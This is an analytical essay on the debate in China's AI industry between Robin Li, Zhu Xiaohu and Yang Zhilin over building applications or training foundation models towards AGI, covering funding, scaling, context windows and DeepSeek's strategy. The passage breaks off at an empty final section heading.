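# Applications first or AGI first: the dispute between Robin Li, Zhu Xiaohu and Yang Zhilin in China's AI industry

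## The dispute, the people and the terms

Since 2023, people in China's artificial intelligence (AI) industry have argued over whether Chinese companies should train their own large AI models or build products on existing ones. Robin Li (李彦宏), chief executive of the search company Baidu, and Zhu Xiaohu (朱啸虎), an investor at GSR Ventures, believed that most companies should build products. Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), founder of the start-up Moonshot AI, believed that a company should put better general models first, because he expected them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all kinds of mental work.

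Li gave his side its best-known slogan at a forum in Shenzhen on 15 November 2023: "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models" (Deng, 2023, *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models*). Three months later, a Tencent News journalist put Zhu's similar views to Yang. Yang replied that, for him, AI was about changing the world over the next ten to twenty years, and that looking for a market in the next year or two was a different way of thinking (Zhang, 2024, *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*).

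### Terms

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains at high cost for general use, so that many products can run on it. An application is a product that uses such a model to do a job for users or businesses. In October 2023, Moonshot released its first model, called moonshot, and an application, Kimi, a chat assistant that could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at a time. Some users began giving Kimi piles of CVs to sort. Yang says in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translated interview, that the company had never tested this use before the launch. A general model is meant to handle a wide range of uses like this. A speaker from MiniMax, a rival model-maker, told the Shanghai Forum in 2026 that such a model resembles Coca-Cola because every customer gets the same product.

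A wrapper (套壳, literally "putting on a shell") is an application that adds little of its own to someone else's model. One example is a website that sends a user's CV to another company's model with two lines of instructions and displays the answer. The word is usually an insult, but at a Beijing forum in 2025 Zhu applied it to AI applications in general and urged start-ups to build them, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"* (2025). He thought the start-ups' protection against competitors had to come from outside the AI.

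Developers pay the owners of most commercial models for access and never see the models themselves. They are usually charged by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and run it on their own machines. Moonshot released Kimi K2 this way in July 2025, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). Open weights matter to the dispute because a company that can download a good model has less reason to train its own.

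A product has product–market fit when it meets a demand strong enough for customers to keep using it and pay. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a company's current subscription and usage income projected over a year. A company that earned $10 million from these sources last month has an ARR of $120 million. This projection does not account for customers who may soon leave.

AGI is the hardest of the terms to define, because the people who use it rarely mean quite the same thing. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports that High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund that trades by mathematical model, named its new AI laboratory DeepSeek in May 2023 and set it the goal of "real human-level artificial intelligence". The MiniMax speaker in Shanghai said that the company had worked from its own "very unique definition" since its first day. Yang told Zhang in February 2024 that "some degree of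 AGI" would exist within three years, and described it as AI that could do many of the things people do today, perhaps better. This is much less demanding than human-level ability at everything, so Yang's forecast could come true while AGI in High-Flyer's sense was still a long way off.

### The model boom of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The Chinese government blocks OpenAI's and Google's services, as The Information noted, so domestic firms competed to supply the Chinese equivalent. Baidu moved early and presented Ernie Bot (文心一言), a chatbot running on its own Ernie models, on 16 March 2023. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and dozens of start-ups also developed models, and the local press called the competition the "war of 100 models".

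DoNews' *朱啸虎错在哪儿？* ("Where did Zhu Xiaohu go wrong?", 2026) dates the founding of Baichuan, StepFun, Moonshot and 01.AI to those same months, and that of DeepSeek to July. Zhipu and MiniMax were older. Ye Qiyi, who led the investment in Moonshot by the food-delivery company Meituan, recalls in 钛媒体's *对话叶奇意*, an interview from July 2026, that by the middle of 2023 investors already valued 01.AI and Baichuan at close to $1 billion each. She thinks Zhipu and MiniMax were valued at more than $1.5 billion. Moonshot's valuation was lower than those of all four.

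Ye's account also helps to explain why others were cautious. China had already been through an AI boom in the 2010s, around four computer-vision companies known as the "four dragons": SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk. When Ye tried to recruit engineers from that generation for Moonshot, about 80% refused, because they had already spent their twenties on AI and gained little from it.

In Shenzhen, Li said that China had 79 large language models in June 2023 and 238 in October, so the number had tripled in about four months. He was counting launches, though, which could include both models trained from scratch at great expense and adaptations of existing ones. The number of companies training their own models from scratch was probably far smaller. Few of the models had government approval for public release. Early in 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen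 Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms' AI* put the total at more than 200, with a little over 40 models and related applications approved. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, put the world total at 1,328 and China's share at 36%, or about 478 models.

Zhang says the mood changed in the middle of 2023, when talk in the industry moved from AGI to commercial uses and investors grew wary. Yang did not fully accept this, and pointed out that Moonshot had closed a funding round in the second half of that year.

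### Li, Zhu and Yang

Li co-founded Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, and is its chairman and chief executive. Baidu trains foundation models and sells access to them.

Zhu, known in English as Allen Zhu, is a managing director at GSR Ventures (金沙江创投), which invests in early-stage companies. Shen describes him in *Chinese venture capital veteran Allen Zhu questions humanoid robots' commercial value* as an early backer of the ride-hailing company Didi and of Xiaohongshu, the social media app called RedNote abroad. In *对话朱啸虎*, 饶 (2026) adds the food-delivery service Ele.me to his investments and says he has been an investor for 19 years. These were consumer internet companies, and none needed to invent a new technology to succeed.

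At an event in March 2023, Zhu said that ChatGPT was too powerful to leave start-ups much room. Three months later Fu Sheng, chief executive of the software company Cheetah Mobile, shared a report of the remarks. He commented that half of Silicon Valley's start-ups were already building around ChatGPT, and asked how Chinese investors could be so fearless in their ignorance. The two quarrelled on social media, where Zhu answered that people should not put blind faith in general-purpose models and described himself as China's most active early investor in specialised AI products. DoNews treats this exchange as the start of Zhu's long campaign against foundation-model start-ups, though Fu was defending the chances of start-ups in general, many of which would build on ChatGPT.

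Yang, born in 1992, trained as a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Carnegie Mellon University, where he took a doctorate in 2019. He also interned at Google Brain and Meta's AI laboratory, and co-founded a company, Recurrent AI, in 2016. He became known for two papers. Transformer-XL let a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, use longer texts at once. XLNet trained a language model to predict words in many different orders, so that it learned from the text on both sides of a gap. His interest in long texts carried over into Kimi. Zhang dates Moonshot's founding to 1 March 2023, while Tech Buzz China gives April. A year later the company had 80 employees.

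### Three questions in one argument

The dispute over applications and AGI involves at least three questions. The first is who should train foundation models: every large technology company, a few specialists, or anyone who can raise the money. The second is who profits, since the firm that trains a model may earn less from it than the firms that build on it. The third is whether AGI is close enough for a company to plan around.

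Founders at the time could see that these were separate decisions. That August, 01.me (2023) published a guide to starting an AI company that listed ten hard questions. "To build or not to build a foundational large model?", "Is your vision AGI?" and "Where is your moat?" were separate entries. A moat is whatever stops competitors from copying a business.

Kai-Fu Lee (李开复), the investor who founded 01.AI, sided in practice with Yang on the first question but sounded much more like Zhu on the need for early revenue. His company trained its own models, but in March 2024 he warned that an investor reckoning was coming for unprofitable AI companies, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*. In a speech that December, he called the shift from foundation models to applications the biggest AI event of the year ahead and said he expected AGI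 in about seven years, according to Sun (2024) in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*.

*What Do Two AI Titans Say About AGI, Open‑Source Models*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, gives a second-hand summary of Zhu's views, in which he places AGI at least five to ten years away. If the summary is right, his estimate was not far from Lee's, yet Lee trained foundation models and Zhu declined to fund any company that did. Their disagreement therefore cannot have been only about the timing of AGI. An investor can decide whether to back a model company based on the price of its shares and the chance of selling them later at a profit, without any view on AGI.

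Someone who expects AGI within a few years may still advise most companies not to train models, believing that only three or four can afford to try. Another person may think AGI is far off but train a model anyway, to avoid depending on a competitor for an essential part of their product.

Li and Yang were also often talking about different things. Li complained that too many companies across China were repeating the same expensive work, while Yang was explaining what one company should aim for. Both could be right if Moonshot was among the few companies that should be training models and most of the other 200 were not. Yang and Zhu disagree more sharply. Zhu told Tencent News that he had put no money into Chinese companies focused on large language models in 2023, and he named Yang. He called Yang an excellent technologist who had not made clear how the business would earn money, the South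 China Morning Post reports.

### The labels 应用派 and AGI信仰

Chinese commentators call Li and Zhu's side 应用派, the "application school" or application-first camp. The label, usually used by journalists and other observers, covers people who want most firms to build applications and leave the training of foundation models to a few. Zhu said, "I believe in applications and those that can commercialise immediately."

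His verb matters because the usual phrase for the other side is AGI信仰, "faith in AGI". Investors use it as a compliment and as a test. Ye says that in early 2023, with no revenue to examine, she and her colleagues at Meituan looked for people whose faith in AGI seemed strong enough. The search led them to Yang, and people in the industry were soon describing him to Zhang as a steadfast believer. Zhu, who does not share this faith, has used the same language. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, he said the company had almost made him believe in AGI.

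Baidu is hard to place in the application school. It has trained models throughout, so it has never belonged to the school if that consists of companies that leave training to others. Li fits only if the label describes advice to the rest of the industry. That advice is consistent with Baidu training models, since a country with few foundation models still needs somebody to make them. But the most prominent advocate of applications was also a supplier of the models they would run on.

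Moonshot fits its label no better. While rivals sold to businesses or looked for niches in healthcare and gaming, it focused on a consumer chatbot, which Yang wanted to become a super app, defined as something all your relatives use. He told interviewers, in remarks that ChinaTalk translated, that AGI and the product were both goals in themselves, and that a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. He objected to the word "application" because it suggested finding uses for a finished technology, whereas he saw users as part of how the model improves. When Zhang suggested that the real divide was between an academic camp and a commercial one, Yang said the academic approach definitely wouldn't work.

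## The argument for building applications: Robin Li and Zhu Xiaohu

Li and Zhu gave similar advice for different reasons, so one argument could be right and the other wrong. Li was concerned with how China should use its computing power, while Zhu was concerned with whether a fund could make money on shares in a model company.

### Li's case against duplicated training

In Shenzhen in November 2023, Li compared a foundation model to an operating system. *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'* (Confino, 2023) reports that he expected developers to write many applications on a small number of models. He cited smartphones as a precedent. Once phones became cheap and popular, companies such as Uber and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, grew large without making phones. Li had not yet seen an equally good AI application in China or the United States.

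If he was right, most further training was wasteful. A training run uses chips and electricity, and a second model with nearly the same abilities gives developers little that is new. Li repeated the charge at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 4 July 2024. *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting* (Chen, 2024) reports that Li mocked an industry that promised shocking announcements one day and epic updates the next, and asked who benefited from them.

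But nobody knew in 2023 which few models were worth training. If each laboratory had an independent 2% chance of finding a much better or cheaper method, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 10% with five laboratories and about 87% with 100. Real laboratories are less independent than this, and a company that adapts an existing model adds almost nothing to the odds, though it also spends much less. Li's complaint therefore applies best to companies that spent heavily to reproduce known methods.

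Open-weight models offer another way to avoid the waste, but Li did not favour them. Liu (2024), in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, reports Li's claim that a closed model is more powerful than an open one of the same size, so an open model would need more parameters to match it, making it slower and more expensive to run. Li accepted open models for teaching and academic research, but thought closed ones were better for business.

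In an internal speech that September, Li said that the gap between models would widen, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with his call for the industry to stop competing on models. If the gap is widening, developers have good reason to care which model they use, and companies that are behind have good reason to keep training theirs. Li's views are consistent only if he wanted a few companies, including Baidu, to keep developing models while the others stopped.

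### Use as the source of value

Li's second premise was that a model, open or closed, is worthless until somebody applies it. In Shanghai he gave the example of express-delivery orders, which a model could handle in 19 seconds instead of three minutes. He also said that AI generated about 30% of Baidu's code.

His evidence of demand for Baidu's own Ernie was weaker than it looked. Liu reports 500 million daily users, up from 200 million two months earlier, while Chen gives similar figures for daily requests. The figures must be for requests, because Ernie's mobile app had only 11.8 million monthly users that October, according to third-party data in 魏 (2024), a Beijing Business Today report titled *杨植麟"另起炉灶"之争*. One customer's software can send a model thousands of requests a day, so the total is a poor measure of how many people found Ernie useful.

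Applications may need better models more than they need more investment, even though an unused model has no value to customers. Zhu gave this objection some support in September 2026, when he told 饶 that the models of earlier years could chat but were not reliable enough for real work. If so, some of the developers who took Li's advice in 2023 were building on models that were too unreliable for their applications.

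刘 (2026) reports in *百度"起大早赶晚集"？* that in November 2026, three years after Shenzhen, Li admitted the industry had still not found the great application he was looking for. He warned that if applications failed to take off, everything beneath them would turn into a bubble.

### "Super capable" applications

Chinese internet companies had long measured success by daily active users, but Li warned in Shanghai against the "super app trap" of chasing a billion of them. He preferred "super capable" applications, which do something valuable for an industry even if few people open them.

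In Li's delivery example, the model saves 161 seconds on each order. A courier company with 100,000 such orders a day would save almost 4,500 hours of work daily, perhaps with only a few hundred employees using the software. Li expected many of these products to be agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and predicted more than a million of them in fields such as healthcare, finance and farming.

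But the company that supplies such a product may not keep much of the value. If several suppliers can save the courier the same 161 seconds, they will undercut one another and the courier will keep most of the gain. A popular consumer product is partly protected from this by its users' habits. The argument also suited Baidu, which was losing the competition for users. In October 2024, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 48.4 million monthly mobile users and Kimi had 16.5 million, both more than Baidu's Ernie.

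### The inverted pyramid

At Baidu's annual conference in November 2025, Li extended his argument to who profits from AI. 青山 (2025), in *李彦宏:AI产业结构正转变为健康的"倒金字塔"*, reports that he described the AI industry of the past as an upright pyramid, in which chips took most of the value, models less, and applications least. He thought this was unsustainable and wanted the pyramid inverted, so that models would produce 10 times as much value as chipmakers earned, and applications 100 times as much.

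Suppose chipmakers earn 1 billion yuan. Models should then produce 10 billion and applications 100 billion, or about 90% of the 111 billion total. If value here means revenue, and application companies are the only customers for models, they spend 10 of every 100 yuan they earn on model access and have 90 left for staff, marketing and profit.

If the figures were reversed, chips would earn 100 billion yuan, models 10 billion and applications 1 billion. Application companies would pay 10 yuan for model access for every yuan they took from customers, and model companies would pay 10 yuan for chips for every yuan they earned. Only investors' money could keep such an industry going. Li was right that this cannot last, but to fix it, each layer needs only to earn more than it pays the layer below. The argument does not show why the multiples should be 10 and 100. Value is also different from revenue,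 as the courier's savings show.

Baidu's revenue looks little like the inverted pyramid. Its core AI business took in 13.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI业务收入占比又过半* (2026), a sponsored page on Caixin. AI cloud infrastructure, which includes renting out AI chips, brought in 8.2 billion of that, or 62%. Infrastructure revenue had grown by about 4 billion yuan in a year, but the core AI business as a whole had grown by only about 3.6 billion, so combined revenue from the rest of the business, including applications, had fallen by roughly 0.4 billion.

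That November Li conceded that selling tokens earned more than selling applications. According to *百度做AI，是"赶晚集"还是长期主义？* (李, 2026), he called this a passing stage and believed that applications would one day earn more. He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to test.

He attributed the delay to businesses installing AI without changing how they worked. According to *百度要建AI新工厂* (魏 and 鲁, 2026), he compared them to factories that had bought electric motors but kept their old layout. He thought this was why managers saw their token bills rise but not their revenue or profit. His explanation fits a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, cited on the Caixin page, in which 80% said AI had made them more efficient but only 37% said it had added to their company's operating profit. However, factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, so many application companies could fail before the delay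 ends.

### Zhu's case as an investor

Zhu wanted to know who would later buy his shares in a model company, and at what price. DoNews reports that he talked to Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of Baichuan, but lost interest because he could see no exit. An exit is a stock-market listing or a sale to another company that lets early investors take their money out. Zhu also chose not to invest in Light Years Beyond, a model start-up founded by Wang Huiwen, whom he had known for years.

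Venture funds commonly wait most of a decade for an exit, so one that nobody could see in 2023 might still appear later. Zhu's objection was stronger when combined with the price. He was used to starting small. His first investments in Ele.me and Xiaohongshu were $250,000 each, and he backed Didi after its founder told him that the company could make a profit at 20,000 rides a day. In AI, he still hoped to spend one or two million yuan to learn whether users would pay for a product.

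A foundation model costs far too much for such a trial. Investors who buy in at the 2023 valuation of about $1 billion need the company to reach at least $10 billion to make ten times their money, and more if it issues new shares. If the starting valuation were $10 million, the company would need to reach only $100 million.

A company can still be a good bet at a high price. An investor who puts equal sums into five companies valued at $1 billion each will get back ten times the total invested if one reaches $50 billion and the other four fail, ignoring dilution from new shares. But a fund that normally writes small cheques would struggle to invest in all five, so Zhu's rule made more sense for GSR than for Alibaba or Tencent.

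He also complained that the model start-ups had no use cases and no data of their own. A search company can learn from its users' queries and offer those users new products, which a new laboratory cannot do. Moonshot began without these advantages, but by October 2024 its chatbot, Kimi, had more mobile users than Baidu's Ernie app, despite Baidu's search business.

Even a start-up that found users would risk being copied by companies with more money and far more customers. But the application start-ups Zhu prefers face the same risk, and an application is usually cheaper to copy than a model. Zhu accepts much of this. In 2026 he told Rao that big companies would dominate agents for office work because they hold their customers' chat records and internal documents. He also said that applications had no barriers to entry, and that speed and execution would decide which ones won. The risk of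 copying is therefore a reason to pay less for any start-up, but not a reason to prefer applications.

In his March 2024 interview with Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News, Zhu also said that more staff and money do not buy product–market fit. If a company has misunderstood its customers, a larger budget only lets it repeat the mistake on a larger scale. He was speaking soon after Alibaba, Meituan and others had put more than $1 billion into Moonshot. His point is sound for most software. With foundation models, though, money also buys the computing power to train a more capable model, which may meet a demand that the old one could not.

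### The quarrel with Fu Sheng and the predictions

Zhu's quarrel with Fu Sheng began with remarks he made in March 2023. DoNews recalls a media headline that had him telling start-ups to give up any fantasy of raising money for the next two or three years. Zhu and Fu were closer than their insults suggested, since both saw room for specialised products. But Zhu's original remark is hard to reconcile with his later advice. If ChatGPT was too powerful to leave start-ups much room, companies building small products around it were also in danger, because OpenAI could add the same features to its next version.

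In 2024 Zhu predicted that no independent large-model company would exist in five years, a claim that can be checked in 2029. He also said that the best outcome for the "six little dragons" (Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, StepFun and 01.AI) was a sale to a big technology company. Whether the first prediction comes true depends on what he meant by "independent", because a start-up can keep its own name and management while relying on Alibaba for much of its money.

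### The advice on wrappers

At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in March 2025, Zhu told founders to use open models such as DeepSeek's instead of training their own, according to TMTPost. Because competitors could use the same models, he wanted start-ups to add something harder to get: a place in the customer's daily workflow, their own hardware, intellectual property or specialised data.

In an online post, Zhu called dirty and labour-intensive work the real moat. He thought companies selling AI-made content should concentrate on editing and delivery. Any competitor can generate a rough advertisement, for instance, but a shop may pay for one with the right prices and product names, delivered in the format its website needs.

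As evidence of demand, he said that many Chinese AI start-ups had reported revenue growth of more than 10% a week and 20% a month. The two figures cannot describe the same companies, since 10% a week compounds to about 46% in four weeks.

The advice is sensible, but it may favour established businesses. A company that already sells software to hospitals has the workflow and the data, and it can download DeepSeek as easily as a start-up can. Hong Jing, the founder of Gaocheng Capital, also questioned how large such businesses could become, noting that Chinese firms made up only 4% of the world's business-software start-ups worth more than $10 billion. Zhu's niches might produce many profitable companies but few large ones, which would matter less to him than to an investor who had to invest a billion dollars.

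### The charge of interest

Baidu sold models, so it stood to gain if other companies gave up training their own. Confino noted in the headline that Baidu had released Ernie 4.0 a month before the Shenzhen speech. Li's preference for closed models also served Baidu's model business.

His company now also earns from other suppliers' models. In 2026 it opened 词元所, an exchange where businesses buy access to models that Baidu has tested and rated. 魏 and 鲁 report that the exchange was handling more than 700 billion tokens a day after a month. Li's argument may still be right, but these commercial interests are a reason to give more weight to evidence from developers than to his account of what they need.

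Zhu's interests were more mixed. His fund, GSR, invested in application start-ups, which benefit when models are cheap. It was also a shareholder in Yang's earlier company, Recurrent AI, which Zhu praised at the Zhongguancun Forum as a successful seller of AI to businesses. Moonshot had set aside 9.5% of its shares for Recurrent's existing shareholders, so when Zhu disparaged model start-ups, he was also criticizing a company in which his fund had a claim.

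That claim became part of a legal dispute in November 2024, when GSR and four other investors in Recurrent began arbitration in Hong Kong against Yang and his co-founder Zhang Yutao. They alleged that the two had raised money and started Moonshot before getting the investors' consent.

Yang answered that he had agreed on the separation with Recurrent's chief executive in February 2023, that Recurrent had received its shares in Moonshot free of charge, and that every Recurrent director had signed the board's approval. Zhu replied that Zhang Yutong, a former GSR partner who became a co-founder of Moonshot, had received nine million shares when the company began in 2023 and had hidden this when she signed the board's approval the following January. A person close to Moonshot told Wei that Zhang had to earn the shares over four years.

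Zhu said he cared more about a public apology from her than about the shares. In December 2024 the two sides still disagreed on the facts, and Wei thought the case could take years. Hong Kong arbitration is confidential by default, so a ruling or settlement might not become public.

### Reception and government policy

Few model-makers took Li's advice. At the same Shanghai conference where he asked what all the models were for, StepFun presented Step-2, a trillion-parameter model. StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, thought AGI required models of that size. Wang Xiaochuan doubted that size alone would be enough, but Chen reports that he wanted a fundamental change in the models themselves. Some financial analysts were closer to Li's view. They thought the Chinese models were too similar and doubted that newcomers could establish themselves against the big companies.

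Deng reports that Li also used his Shenzhen appearance to ask the government for policies to encourage AI-native applications. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, research, consumption and public services. The plan set adoption targets for AI devices, agents and similar applications of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

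The plan's emphasis on use resembles what Li had requested, but this is weak evidence that he influenced it. The government had launched a similar "Internet Plus" policy in 2015, long before his speech. The plan also called for stronger foundation models, so the State Council did not choose applications over models.

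## The argument for building towards AGI: Yang Zhilin

Yang based his argument on the claim that general models keep getting better as companies make them bigger, whereas Zhu based his on share prices and Li based his on the waste of chips and electricity. Yang set out his argument in two interviews in February 2024, with Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese online publication, and with Zhang of Tencent News.

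### Scale and obsolescence

Yang relied on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall fairly predictably as it gets more parameters, data and computing power. He thought nothing else had really worked in 70 or 80 years of AI research. When Zhang asked how likely scaling was to fail in the end, Yang put the probability at about zero. But he thought some designs were not worth enlarging. BERT, the most popular language model design of 2019, could have been made much bigger, but it would never have learned to write an article.

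By November 2024, Yang was more careful. According to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, he told reporters that extra computing power might no longer solve the problem directly because good data had become scarce. He now expected most progress to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training rewards its successful attempts. He still called this scaling, but his premise becomes very hard to refute if the thing to be scaled can change.

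Yang cited what had happened to customer-service software as a warning to application companies. Before ChatGPT, many companies built this software on slot filling, which extracts predefined kinds of information from a customer's message. From "two tickets to Chengdu on Friday", the software would record a number, a destination and a day. Engineers had to define these slots for each new business. A large language model can do the same job from a written instruction, so much of this work lost its value. Yang called this a "dimensionality reduction attack" (降维打击), a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction, and said that a company building only applications might be crushed within a year.

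The example is weaker evidence than he wanted. ChatGPT made the slot-filling code obsolete, but a company that ran customer service for 50 banks still had its contracts and its connections to the banks' systems, and could switch to a new model. Zhang raised a similar point when she asked whether an application company could quietly upgrade the model under its product. Yang answered that such a company could not make its model bigger than those of the model companies. He said technology was the only new variable of the era, so the most successful products would need the strongest technology.

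This works only if the companies that train the best models keep them to themselves, at least for a while. If other developers can rent or download an equally good model straight away, each upgrade helps those developers too. Yang expected open models to stay behind closed ones because closed models would attract the talent and capital. He thought a company that gave away a large model had probably already fallen behind.

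He allowed some exceptions, including copywriting tools and the image generator Midjourney. In these cases existing models were already a huge improvement on having nothing, and later improvements would matter less. A company could succeed there by focusing on the application, but he thought the biggest opportunities were elsewhere.

### "Lossless long context is everything"

Moonshot could not beat OpenAI on size alone, so Yang also bet on long context windows. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, including the user's instructions, any attached documents and the conversation so far. If a contract is longer than the window, the model has to work without part of it.

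Yang compared the context window to a computer's memory, which began small and grew by several orders of magnitude. By his figures, the language tool word2vec used about five words of context, recurrent networks about 20, an improved kind called LSTMs several dozen, and transformers several thousand. By 2024 the best systems could handle hundreds of thousands. He said today's problems would disappear with a context of one billion.

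The Overseas Unicorn interviewers best remembered Yang's line "Lossless long context is everything." By lossless, Yang meant that the model should be able to find and reason about any detail in a very long text. This takes a lot of computation because a standard transformer compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

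He thought it was worth the cost because he saw personalisation as the main value of AI products. The usual way to adapt a model to one customer or task was fine-tuning, or training it further on examples. Yang expected fine-tuning to disappear eventually, because the model could use the customer's whole history instead.

Suppose a maths teacher asks Kimi for a worksheet every week. To fine-tune a model for her, an engineer would collect a few hundred worksheets she liked and train the model on them, which changes its parameters. With a long enough context window, the model needs no further training because it can process all her earlier requests and complaints ("no cartoons", "Class 3 still can't do fractions") along with the new request. If each week's exchange came to 2,500 characters, Kimi's original limit of 200,000 would hold 80 weeks of them. Five months after the launch, Moonshot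 raised the limit to two million, according to The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI* (2025), which would be enough for about 15 years of exchanges.

The teacher could also keep her history when the model changed. Fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new model, but the text of her old conversations can be given to the next one as it is. This suited Yang's expectation that better models would keep replacing old ones. But it weakens his claim that a competitor could not replicate a user's history. If a rival chatbot had an equally good context window, the teacher could paste her old conversations into it.

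Yang also expected context length to grow exponentially, but Moonshot's own figures do not support this so far. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* reports that Kimi K3, the company's flagship model of July 2026, has a context window of up to one million tokens. The Wire China counts a token as about one Chinese character, so this is roughly half the limit Moonshot announced in March 2024. Yang had warned that length meant little without accuracy, and the newer model may still use its context better.

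Long context windows turned out to be useful for reasoning too, because models that reason step by step write long workings before they answer, and these have to fit in the window. The Moonshot paper *Kimi K1.5* (2025) treats context length as a limit on how much of this reasoning a model can do. Yang had already called long text the first step of his moonshot and reasoning the second.

### How a start-up could pay for AGI

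Yang wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's technical idealism with ByteDance's business sense. He admired OpenAI for committing to scaling when many researchers thought it was crazy or a scam. But he believed that a company with no interest in commercial value would struggle to make a great product or improve the technology behind it.

He hoped to connect the two through a data flywheel, in which users' feedback improves the model and the better model attracts more users. He said Midjourney already worked like this, but language models did not yet, because each new base model made feedback on the previous one almost useless. He expected user data to become more important later, without saying when.

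Around the end of 2022, while in the United States, Yang calculated that he would need at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people, because nobody would have thought it possible. By early 2024 Moonshot had raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.25 billion). Much of this came from Alibaba, which paid about $800 million for around 36% of the company, according to Sacra's *Moonshot Dependency on Alibaba Ecosystem*. Alibaba, Moonshot's largest known backer, also competes with it by training its own Qwen models.

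Yang put the full cost of AGI far higher, at tens of billions of dollars in ChinaTalk's translation and hundreds of billions in another translation of the same interview. Even $20 billion would have been 16 times what Moonshot had raised.

He planned to fund the work in stages. GPT-4 had cost only tens of millions of dollars to train, he said, so a start-up could afford to catch up with it. Good models would then attract more investment, as the Claude models had done for the American company Anthropic. Later Moonshot would have to earn money from its products by charging for each completed task and selling advertising. Meanwhile it would keep its team small. In November 2024 Yang said the company had more chips per employee than any other major Chinese model start-up.

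### Yang's answer to Zhu

Zhang asked Yang about Zhu's view that two or three months of training on Llama, Meta's open model, could produce something good enough to replace workers immediately. Yang answered by talking about the next ten to twenty years. He added that product–market fit mattered, but that a company that rushed to find it was likely to be overtaken by a better model.

The ten-to-twenty-year horizon must refer to how long AGI would take to change the world, since Yang expected some degree of AGI within three years. He also thought that in 50 years AGI would be as interchangeable as electricity. Model companies would then have little reason to expect high profits, so they would have to make their money before that.

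Yang and Zhu disagreed about whether a product built on the models of 2024 could last. Zhu thought a team could find customers with existing technology, while Yang thought better technology would change what customers could use, just as GPT-4 had allowed applications that GPT-3.5 could not support. He proposed a "Moore's Law" under which the number of uses would grow exponentially.

But Zhu and Yang were often judging different investments. If a fund puts one million yuan into an application that earns back several times as much in 18 months, Zhu has done well even if a new model destroys the business in its third year. The same application would be almost irrelevant to a company that had raised more than $1 billion. Yang's advice made sense for Moonshot, and Zhu's for a founder with a small budget and a customer ready to pay.

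Yang also told Zhang that having no users and no income was "definitely not okay", and that Moonshot could already see the beginnings of product–market fit. He said less about Zhu's worry over how investors would sell their shares. When Zhang suggested that the big companies would buy the model start-ups, Yang said this was not certain and that close partnerships, like Microsoft's with OpenAI, were likely. Such a partnership may pay for chips, but it does not by itself return money to a venture fund.

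### Liang Wenfeng's version

Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋), the founder of High-Flyer and DeepSeek, also put AGI first, but with a different plan. In May 2023 he said that DeepSeek would do research and leave applications to others. He wanted to test the idea that human thinking is essentially a language process. If it is, human-like AGI might emerge from language models. He admitted that he probably could not find a commercial reason for this research.

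In July 2024 Liang explained why the research had to include model design. Many Chinese companies had copied Llama's structure, which he called reasonable for anyone who wanted to release an application quickly. For AGI, he said in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of the interview, his company needed new structures that could get more ability out of limited resources. He estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice the computing power of the world's best because of weaker structures and training methods, and that learning less from their data doubled that to four times the computing power for the same result.

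DeepSeek had already made progress on this problem. Its V2 model, released that May, used a new method called multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information a model stores about earlier tokens to 5–13% of the memory the usual method needs. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Liang said this left a small profit. These results are better evidence for his approach than a statement of faith in AGI, but they show only that research on model structure can make models cheaper.

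Liang and Yang differed most on money and users. Yang needed outside investors. Liang had approached venture capitalists in 2023 and found that they wanted early products and a way to sell their shares, so he relied on High-Flyer, which owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By 2024 he had no plans to raise money and said the real obstacle was the ban on advanced chips. Yang saw users as part of how a model would reach AGI, but Liang said winning them was not his main purpose, even when he cut prices. Liang also published his models openly, which Yang thought at the time would be unwise for a market leader.

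When his interviewer asked about Zhu, Liang called him logically consistent but said Zhu's approach suited companies that wanted to make money quickly. He argued that the most profitable American companies had spent years building up their technology. Liang's plan still included many companies of the kind Zhu liked, because he wanted other firms to build products on DeepSeek's models and expected a long chain of specialists between the model and the customer.

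He was less certain than Yang about timing. He told 暗涌, the outlet that published both interviews, that AGI might take two, five or ten years and that his own staff did not agree on a route. In minutes of an investor meeting that leaked in July 2026, he still argued that better models would undercut products built on older technology, and still showed little interest in consumers, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

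### Chips, rivals and imitation

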